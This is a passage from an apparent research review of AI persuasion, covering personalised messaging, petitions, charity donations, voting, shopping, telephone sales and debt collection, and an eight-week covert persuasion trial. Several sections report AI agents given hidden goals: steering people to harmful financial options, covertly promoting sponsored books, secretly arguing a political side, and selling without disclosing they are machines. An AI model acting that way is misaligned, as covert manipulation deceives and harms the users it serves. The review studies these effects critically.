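| The person's own reasons | A written answer, old posts or earlier chats | Answer a nurse's complaint that no buses run after her night shift |
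| Signals during the conversation | Her replies, or sensors that record her voice, pulse or pupils | Drop the cost argument when her answers get shorter |

Any chat agent receives the person's replies, so it can adapt to the person even without a profile. This makes it hard to find a conversation with no personalisation to use as a comparison.

### Demographic facts

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, gender and politics. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) cites the main result, which is that the odds of people coming to agree more with their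 opponent were just over 80% higher when that opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a human. The rise in probability is smaller. If 40% of people moved towards a human opponent, an 80% rise in the odds would mean that about 55% moved towards GPT-4.

The 80% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Dalmiere and colleagues nevertheless cite it as the gain over a persuader without personal data. GPT-4 without the data also did slightly better than people, though the difference could be due to chance. The data may have helped, but by less than the 80% figure suggests.

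In an experiment with 8,587 people, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that messages GPT-4 tailored to each reader were not clearly more persuasive than its generic ones (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, 2024).

In two experiments for *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed 1,300 Americans six short posts for cancer charities and let them divide ten cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Two posts suited the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, two addressed nobody in particular, and two suited someone very different. For example, the last two posts for a religious, right-wing man over 55 would be aimed at young, secular, left-wing women.

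In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts brought in no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts brought in the least. In the second, readers gave 13.7% of their bonus to each correctly tailored post, 11.1% to each generic one and 11.0% to each wrongly tailored one. The human writers in the second experiment wrote for people like themselves and competed for prizes, which may have improved their tailored posts. Readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 against 4.94 out of 7).

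The tailored posts in the second experiment may have gained only by taking money from the others, since all six competed for the same ten cents, so the result may not mean that tailoring increases total giving. The penalty for wrong tailoring also matters to anyone who buys unreliable data. If a correct profile earned a charity an extra £1 and a wrong one cost it £2, the charity would need correct profiles for more than two thirds of people to gain overall. But real errors are usually milder than mistaking someone for their opposite.

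Personal details can also distract from the argument. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city whose experts wanted to set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant running GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some participants, it explained the same arguments through analogies with their job, studies or hobbies. This version lowered confidence in the experts by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than the plain version. Adding praise and emojis instead of analogies weakened the effect by a similar amount, but an assistant that used all three was about as persuasive as the plain one.

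The personalised answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about the flood barrier. They may have diluted the argument, though the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the personal references. Neither change had a detectable effect on decisions. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

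### Personality

Psychologists have long hoped that personality would be a better guide to tailoring messages than age or gender. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), by Sandra Matz and colleagues, reported four studies with 1,788 participants in total. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles outperformed messages that ignored the profiles. Almog Simchon and colleagues, cited by Eder and colleagues, found that AI-written political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality, although the effects were small.

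Meguellati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a much older model, write one-line phone advertisements for two personality types, and showed 400 people either these advertisements or ones written by people. People high in openness, who tend to like new ideas, rated the AI advertisement for their type 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71. The AI advertisement for people high in neuroticism, who tend to worry, did no better with its intended audience (3.84) than with other people (4.00).

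The result for openness is weak evidence for tailoring, because it compares two kinds of people looking at the same advertisement. People who like new things may like any phone advertisement more, and the experiment had no generic one for comparison. In a second experiment, 800 people chose between advertisements made by humans and advertisements made with newer AI models. None of the advertisements were aimed at a personality type, and people preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time. This shows that an advertiser can gain from AI without knowing anything about the customer, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring.

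Eder and colleagues tested whether an agent is more persuasive when its own personality matches the person's. They had 1,000 British participants discuss subjects such as space exploration with a version of GPT-5 that behaved like either an extrovert or an introvert. Matching personalities had no detectable effect on how far participants' opinions moved.

They also found that participants rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their opinions more when it disagreed. This casts doubt on some of the earlier successes, because many studies of tailoring ask people how persuasive a message seems, and a message that suits someone may seem persuasive without changing their mind. Even ratings don't always improve. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found no detectable link between fitting a single message to someone's personality and the rating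 they gave it straight afterwards.

### The person's own reasons

The large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they used much more detailed information about each person and tested it in three ways. The simplest was to include the person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it in the model's instructions. The researchers also trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with the same information plus nine more details, including age, party, trust in AI and how important the person found the issue. Finally, they gave all of this information to the reward model that picked each reply.

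Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None of the methods added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Removing the personal information would therefore have reduced the average conversation's effect by about 5%. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which required no personal information, added over five times as much as personalisation.

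Knowing someone's actual reasons helped little. One likely explanation is that people gave their reasons in the conversation anyway, so the model without a profile soon had the same information.

A person's past writing might reveal things they wouldn't think to mention. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. They trained a system to search a user's old posts and comments, write a short profile and predict whether a given reply would change that user's mind.

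A Llama model with 70 billion parameters would rank a successful reply above an unsuccessful one about 65% of the time without the person's history and 68% with it. A score that balances missed successes against false alarms improved more, from 0.33 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. With GPT-4o mini, adding the history made the ranking slightly worse. Profiles that listed only demographic facts did worse than the trained profiles. Which parts of a person's history were useful depended on the topic, and old posts on the same subject were often among the least useful. An operator would also have to use the better predictions to write better arguments, which the researchers didn't attempt.

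More time with a person doesn't guarantee a larger effect either. Velez and colleagues tested eight weeks of covert persuasion and found little effect, even though the chatbot's instructions took account of each user's starting position. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot no more competent when it personalised its replies using a survey or its memory of earlier sessions.

### Signals during the conversation

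*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is a small test of Rosenberg's prediction that agents would one day read people's pupils. Its 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against one of their opinions each time. The model received the measurements in two of these conversations.

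Before participants knew about this, they rated the model with the measurements 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the model without them 2.33. Across all conversations, people moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. The average difference in attitude change was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

These are large gains for such a small study, but the measurements may not have caused them. Whenever the model received the measurements, it also received an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It then asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which might have been more persuasive regardless of the person's pulse.

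An earlier test of the model's replies separated the effects of the data and the instruction. Judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both, 38 when it had only the instruction, and 7 when it had only the data. So the model responded to the data, but nobody checked whether it interpreted them correctly, and someone else's heart rate might have worked just as well.

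An agent can also infer a profile from text alone. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade simulated people, played by another model from written profiles. Giving the persuader the right profile raised its persuasion scores by 18% on average, while an irrelevant profile gave no consistent gain. When the persuader instead used a profile that a small model had guessed from the conversation, it got about half the gain.

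If this worked on real people, an agent could get much of the benefit of a profile without any stored data. But a simulated person's behaviour comes largely from the profile, so a persuader that has read it can predict that behaviour more easily than it could predict a real person's.

### Why the results conflict

Knowing the person may add little to a good generic argument, especially in a long conversation. Suppose one of twenty possible arguments would change a woman's mind about the charge on cars. An agent that makes ten of them at random has a 50% chance of including it, while an agent that makes only one has a 5% chance. Knowing which argument she needs therefore helps much more in a short advertisement than in a long conversation. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear gain from personalizing single messages.

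The information may also have little to do with the issue. Whether a woman drives to work probably affects her view of the charge more than her age does. Yazan and colleagues cite Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz's argument that tailoring to a trait shouldn't help if the person doesn't care about that trait, and that personality or moral values should work better. That seems plausible, although the instruction to appeal to moral values did badly in the British experiments. The models had to infer those values, so better information might have helped.

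Some studies didn't compare personalised messages with unpersonalised ones. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every participant received personalised answers. A later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when the researchers added a group without it in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference. Thomas Costello and colleagues, who used AI conversations to weaken conspiracy beliefs, also personalised every persuasive conversation. Their results show that the conversations worked, but not how much personalisation contributed.

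### An experiment that would isolate the gain

Hölbling and colleagues note that most studies of AI persuasion still use the same message for everyone. A better test would use one model with one set of instructions and hold the length of its replies constant. The researchers would collect a profile from every participant, then randomly give the agent that person's profile, a stranger's profile or no profile. The results might look like this:

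| Profile the agent receives | Average opinion change (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0 points |
| A random stranger's | 8.0 points |
| The person's own | 9.5 points |

The difference between the person's own profile and a stranger's is 1.5 points, which shows that the agent is using accurate information. But the operator gains only 0.5 points from having the data, because without it the agent would use no profile, not a stranger's. A study that compared only those two profiles would make the data look three times as valuable as it is.

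The test would need about 14,400 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.5 points, assuming that people's final opinions still varied by 15 points (one standard deviation) after allowing for where they started. With 200 in each group, it could reliably detect only gains above about 4 points. Small studies will usually miss a gain the size of the one in the British experiments, and the few that detect it will tend to overestimate it.

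Researchers could repeat the test with each kind of information, in both single messages and conversations. To test heart rate, they would give the agent either the person's own readings or a recording of someone else's, with the same instruction to adapt in both cases.

### Choosing whom to contact

Personal data can also be used to decide whom to approach, which even this experiment wouldn't measure. In the British experiments, conversations moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. An operator that used personal data to approach only people who disagreed would therefore change opinions by 5.8 more points per conversation, over 13 times the gain from tailoring. Those extra points wouldn't necessarily win votes, but the same data could help a campaign find undecided voters.

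Personal details are more useful to a fraudster than to an honest campaign. A fraudster who knows that a woman's husband died last month and which bank she uses can choose her as a target and tell her a believable lie. Hiding such details could help protect her from fraud even if it did little to weaken an honest campaign's arguments.

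## Whether a conversation changes votes, purchases and donations

Typed conversations with AI have led people to sign petitions, donate part of a small bonus and choose one product over another. The evidence on votes is weaker because it relies on how people say they will vote. Studies of telephone calls are mostly older, and their findings conflict.

### Signing a petition

In the two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14,779 British adults could sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, tree protection and the treatment of pigs. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. These effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier petition experiments that the researchers reviewed, though the earlier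 results vary a lot.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most didn't collect the most signatures, so the researchers used the second experiment to find out what gets people to sign. They gave the models one of eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Points added to signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Planning | Get the person to settle when, where and how they would act | 21.2 |
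| Small commitments | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Four others | Stir emotion, appeal to identity, evoke future regret, or show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Build a case from evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

Facts about the issue changed opinions the most and produced the fewest signatures. Similarly, in the first experiment, the versions of the AI that people said taught them more also changed opinions more (correlation 0.87), but they didn't collect more signatures (correlation −0.15). This makes sense if the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. Someone who already wants more trees protected doesn't need another statistic about woodland, but might need a push to fill in the form.

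With about 1,000 people per strategy, a gap of 2 or 3 points could be chance, so the combined strategy may be no better than planning alone. Even the worst strategy added 16.2 points, so most of the effect probably comes from something all eight shared: people spent several minutes on the subject with a model that was trying to get them to sign. Neither experiment tested a two-line reminder, which might have worked nearly as well.

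The effect seems to shrink as the action takes more money or effort. In the first experiment, participants could also decide whether money raised for the petition's sponsor should go to another charity instead, which cost them nothing. The conversation made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the sponsor. They could also give the sponsor part of their own bonus, and the conversation increased this donation by 4.9% of the bonus, or 8p on average. They could also click a button up to 100 times to earn the sponsor 3p a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but this gain is no longer clear without the petition on child poverty.

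### Giving money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a fundraising contest between Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity after a typed conversation, which usually lasted about ten minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6%. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13p more each.

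The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves. Knowing what 50p buys gives people a reason to donate 50p, whereas facts about how many children are poor show only that the problem is serious. The AI's gain was more than four times the 4.9% in the petition experiment, where the models asked for a signature and donations were a secondary measure. The charities and models also differed between the two experiments, but an agent probably gets more of whatever its operator tells it to ask for.

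A chatbot's personality may have little effect on how much people donate. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested a charity's chatbot with eight personalities that varied in optimism, authority and style of reasoning, and found no clear difference in the amounts donated.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from making an ordinary donation. According to its own records, AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Participants in the experiment could give at most £1, which they had only just been promised. The petition experiment, with bonuses from 50p to £4, provides limited evidence about larger sums. Among people offered £2 or £4, the conversation raised gifts by 12p, about 4% of the average bonus in that group, so the share given held up fairly well as bonuses increased. But even the £4 bonus was much smaller than AppcoUK's average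 donation, and it came from a researcher rather than from participants' wages.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The neutral group started with only 341 people, so the follow-up could easily have missed an effect of a few pence. Still, a charity can't count on one conversation to produce regular donors unless they set up a monthly payment before it ends.

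### Voting

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table compares participants whose AI supported the named candidate with those whose AI supported the rival.

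| Country | Candidate | Extra share choosing the candidate, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

This comparison exaggerates the effect of each conversation, because the two groups moved in opposite directions. Compared with the same people's earlier answers, support for the AI's candidate rose by 1.4 to 2.1 points in the United States and 5.0 to 7.2 points in Canada. The American effects are probably smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump, which fits the sceptics' argument about loyalty.

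Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote. In the United States, supporters of a candidate gave answers about 2 points higher after talking with an AI that backed their candidate than after talking with one that backed the rival. The median answer was already 100%, so many people could not give a higher one. Among those who started below 100%, the difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. As with the petitions, the AI both changed opponents' preferences and mobilised people who already agreed.

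The results on turnout elsewhere are less convincing. In Poland, only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote. In Canada there was no clear effect overall, although people whose stated likelihood of voting began below the median raised it by more than 5 points. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, because people who give a low answer one time tend to give a higher one the next. People who start at 100% can only go down, as Carney's supporters did by 1.2 points.

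All of these measures rely on what participants told researchers. A referee pointed out in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) that the study did not measure real behaviour such as turnout. Nature Asia (2025) added that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

#### What turnout records could show

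The secret ballot hides how people voted, but researchers can use public turnout records to measure whether an agent gets people to vote, without relying on self-reports. They would randomly split a list of registered voters in half, have the agent contact one half, and compare turnout in the two halves after the election.

Researchers need far fewer people if they assign them to groups after they reply, rather than dividing the whole contact list beforehand. Suppose that half the people on the list normally vote, 1% of those contacted reply, and a conversation raises turnout among those who reply by 5 points. Turnout across everyone contacted then rises by only 0.05 points. By the formula used earlier for comparing framings, detecting that would take about 16 million people in each group. If the researchers instead wait for replies, and then randomly give the people who replied either the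 persuasive agent or one that only answers questions about polling places, they need about 1,600 in each group. The Wisconsin campaign had 10,000 replies, which was enough for the second design.

Researchers could test whether anyone switched sides by randomly assigning whole precincts and comparing the official counts, but results vary between precincts by far more than a few replies in each could change them. A post-election survey is more practical, but it again relies on what people say they did.

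### Buying

Experiments on purchases range from imaginary choices to real sales, and the effects look smaller as the choices become more realistic. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) described an early test in which an AI shopping assistant steered people's choices between two products, often without their noticing.

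In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options included products that were excessive or didn't exist. Some people talked with an agent that tried to help them, some with an agent that had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the rest with an agent that had both this kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics.

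In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent and 28.3% with the helpful one, according to the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which is still a large gap. Adding the list of tactics did not increase the effect (59.6% moved to a harmful option), so the hidden goal alone was enough to produce it. Most participants described the manipulative agents as helpful.

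However, participants in this trial were choosing imaginary products and could not lose money, so they had little reason to look for reviews or question the assistant's recommendation. The helpful agent also steered people towards the good option, so the gap measures the difference between good and bad advice, not the effect of a manipulative agent compared with deciding alone.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested more realistic choices. In it, 2,012 American eBook readers each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. A computer secretly marked one book in five as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was told to promote them, the share rose to 61.2%. It fell only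 to 55.5% with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and to 40.7% when the chatbot tried to hide what it was doing.

The chatbot seems to have worked largely by making the competing books sound worse. It gave them short, flat descriptions and added caveats, and these tactics predicted people's choices better than its praise for the sponsored books did. The models chose when to use each tactic, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused people's choices.

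After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet 61% to 70% of people in every group took the dollar. People kept sponsored books as often as other books, which the researchers read as a sign of genuine conviction. But most people preferred a dollar to the book, so they can't have cared much which book it was. That makes 61.2% a poor guide to how often a chatbot could steer someone's choice of car or mortgage. The sponsored books were also selected at random, so accepting one did the reader little harm.

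*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest test with real customers. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo, the sales agent he tested. Javo is a model that the company trained further on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites were randomly assigned to see no agent, Javo, or a leading general-purpose model with the same tools and interface. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. The confidence interval, 5.1% to 14.9%, is wide even with millions of visitors because most buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

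Among visitors who talked with an agent, Javo's conversion rate (the share who bought something) was 21.6% higher than the general model's. An increase of that size would, for example, raise a rate of 9.0% to about 10.9%. This is the best evidence so far that an operator with many records can build an agent that sells better. The political experiments could support that argument only for opinions. But some of the gain may come from ordinary service, such as telling a customer whether a jacket comes in her size, rather than from persuasion.

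On 20 of the sites, Javo converted 11.26% of the people it talked with, and the sites' own human staff converted 11.20%. The large lead that AI had over debaters and canvassers didn't appear here, perhaps because shop staff know their products and their customers have come to buy. But Javo's conversations cost only 1.8% as much as the staff's, so a shop that could never afford to have staff greet every visitor can now use AI to do it.

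### Selling and collecting debts by telephone

The best-known telephone experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), predates the current generation of language models. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, customers were 79.7% less likely to buy than when it didn't.

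Luo's customers, who could hang up, were curt when they knew they were talking to a machine, and their calls were much shorter. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Tomaino's typed experiments, where participants had agreed to a conversation and those who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more.

How much disclosure reduces responses also depends on the purpose of the call. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, a haulage platform's voice agent called 11,000 truck drivers. Saying at the start that it was a chatbot reduced the probability of a response by only about 11%, presumably because drivers want to hear about work whoever is calling. Adding filler words and interjections to the agent's speech made conversations 24.9% longer and raised drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1%. These features still helped when the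 agent disclosed that it was a chatbot.

#### Asking for something people don't want to do

The customers in Luo's experiment heard about an attractive loan renewal, and the truck drivers heard about work. Debt collection is a harder test because the borrower gains little from agreeing. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers.

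A lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI permanently and passed larger ones to human callers within six days. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above this cutoff, because those borrowers should otherwise be alike. The AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers after a month, and 5 points less after a year.

The lender also ran a randomised experiment with larger debts. AI called half the borrowers for the first few days before people took over, while people called the other half throughout. By the fifth day the AI was 12 points behind. Human callers then recovered most of the difference, but a gap of about 1 point remained a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called were 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments. Even after accounting for the human callers' pay, the AI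 was worth using only on small debts.

Promises may explain part of the gap. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a human, and those who promised an AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obligation to a machine and less shame in front of one. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) asked 3,514 people in eleven European countries about scripted calls from human or AI collectors. People felt less judged by the AI voice, as Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* reported. Two of the three researchers work for a collection firm, which might like to present this as a benefit to borrowers, but it could equally be a reason why AI calls bring in less money.

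The Chinese lender's system was primitive by current standards. It sorted whatever the borrower said into seven categories, answered from a script, and spoke in a voice people easily recognised as synthetic. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two field experiments in which AI collectors that didn't identify themselves collected 49% to 94% more than human staff when the AI was instructed to be friendly to people who were slightly late and stern with people who were repeatedly late. When its instructions set the wrong tone for the borrower, the AI did worse than the staff, because it never departed from them. The poor results in Choi's study may therefore be due more to that system's voice and script than to a general weakness of AI callers.

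#### What a voice changes

Newer systems can hold a much freer conversation. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found that job applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer. This shows that a voice agent can now manage a long conversation with consequences for the other person, though interviewing isn't persuasion. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes an agent that uses a language model and a sales playbook drawn from top human sellers' calls. Its developers compared it with human sellers on 22 criteria, including objection handling and closing, but a good score on these criteria doesn't show that the agent can make sales.

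Only one of these newer studies tested spoken persuasion directly, and it had just 24 participants. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), four spoken exchanges with an AI changed participants' views more than a neutral conversation did. Participants could also read a transcript during the conversation, unlike people on a phone call.

An agent delivers facts more slowly by voice than in text. This may matter much less when the aim is to get someone to act, because giving facts about the issue was the least effective way to collect signatures. More effective methods, such as settling on a plan and building up small commitments, need few words and suit a phone call.

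A call also puts people under pressure to answer at once. Someone who receives a text can leave it for an hour, look up a claim or show it to a friend. On the phone a pause is awkward, and the listener has to remember a claim to check it later. The agent can also hear hesitation and speak warmly or sternly, which seems to have made a large difference in the debt-collection experiments. Human callers have these advantages too, so a voice may not help AI more than it helps them.

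The debt study suggests that people who know they are talking to a machine may not feel bound by promises they make to it, even when it sounds natural. In the petition experiments, people who made small commitments to an AI did go on to sign, but they signed a few minutes later, while the borrowers had hours to change their minds. An operator using AI callers would therefore do best to ask for something the listener can finish during the call, such as a card payment. A rule against deciding on the spot would protect the listener most against requests of this kind.

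## Whether people meet persuasive AI outside paid studies

Most of the experiments described so far involved people who had agreed to a conversation. Outside such studies, few people talk at length with an AI that is trying to persuade them. In the 2026 campaigns with the clearest figures, about 1% to 2% of voters answered an AI agent's texts. An assistant that added arguments to everyday chats reached a larger share of people but barely changed their views. People also ask chatbots political questions on their own initiative. These questions make up a tiny share of chatbot conversations, but chatbots have so many users that a lot of voters could still be asking them.

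### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Like commercial assistants, it could search the web, write code and talk aloud. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option for harder tasks. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to plan trips, check political claims and do other tasks with the assistant so they would get used to it.

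The researchers then randomly divided participants into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the person was already discussing a topic such as jobs, money or taxes. The other 1,738 people used the assistant without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of those 1,738 had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

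After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject of basic income, although it should have been an easy one for the persuader. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits naturally into talk about work and money. After that, the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the group, and in about 3.4% of their conversations.

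| Change towards the side the AI argued | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no item | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect is so small that it is hard to tell from chance. The researchers call it statistically significant because their planned test looked only for movement in the intended direction, which makes significance easier to reach. The open conversation had about ten times the effect in a single sitting.

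### Why the covert arguments did so little

The 40% of people who never came across the subject explain only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only people who heard them, their average effect on those people was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. So the effect shrank more because the arguments were weak than because they did not reach everyone.

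The effect was weak partly because the arguments were short. The sentences about basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Many people had also heard the arguments well before the final survey. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. This suggests that the effect faded quickly, although people who discussed money that day may differ from everyone else.

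Hearing more arguments didn't seem to persuade people more. The researchers used each person's earlier chats to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions heard over twice as many arguments as the third with the lowest, but their views moved no further. The estimate is imprecise, so repetition could still have had a modest effect.

The assistant was more persuasive in a side test where the subject was certain to come up. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. For some participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it was instructed to present both sides. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income.

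The assistant concealed its aim in this test too, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why the main experiment had so little effect. This test probably had a larger effect mainly because people spent a whole conversation on the subject instead of hearing a passing remark. The effect on social media views fell to 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03, which could be chance.

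### What the experiment rules out

The experiment is good evidence that a company could not swing its users' opinions within two months by adding a discreet instruction to its assistant. The models were able to persuade people when they could argue at length. In a separate test with 1,000 people, DeepSeek moved views on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. The open conversation moved people from the same sample a long way, so the participants weren't unusually stubborn.

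A company that tried this would also risk annoying its customers. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.1 standard deviations. But the group didn't send clearly fewer messages during the eight weeks, so a real company might not have lost users.

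The researchers deliberately tested restrained persuasion, and a company could go further. It could train the model to persuade, let it argue for longer, give it slanted sources, or have it lean the same way on many subjects at once. Each change would give outside auditors more to find, but might also persuade people much better. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone might spend with a companion app. Because the covert effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so the experiment can't show how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

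Other features of the design probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so the assistant had more chances to persuade them than it would have with many ordinary users. Views on abortion or a presidential candidate would also be harder to change than views on basic income.

Even a very small effect could matter for an assistant with many users. If the estimate of 1 percentage point is right, an assistant with 50 million users would change the answers of 500,000 of them. But the interval for that estimate includes zero, so the true number could also be close to zero.

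### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

A campaign's texting agent can argue openly and at length, but only with people who reply. In October, CBS News reported that a growing number of campaigns were trying such agents, which can hold thousands of conversations a day. The agents record what voters care about, but only some try to change their minds. Nobody knows how many campaigns use them, partly because clients don't want publicity, according to vendors who spoke to NPR. Convos, which built the assistant for the Wisconsin court election, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. By July 2026 it was about halfway to its target of more than 100 campaigns for the year.

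Most voters ignore the texts. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, writes that one campaign got responses from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. The reply rate in Wisconsin was about 0.9%.

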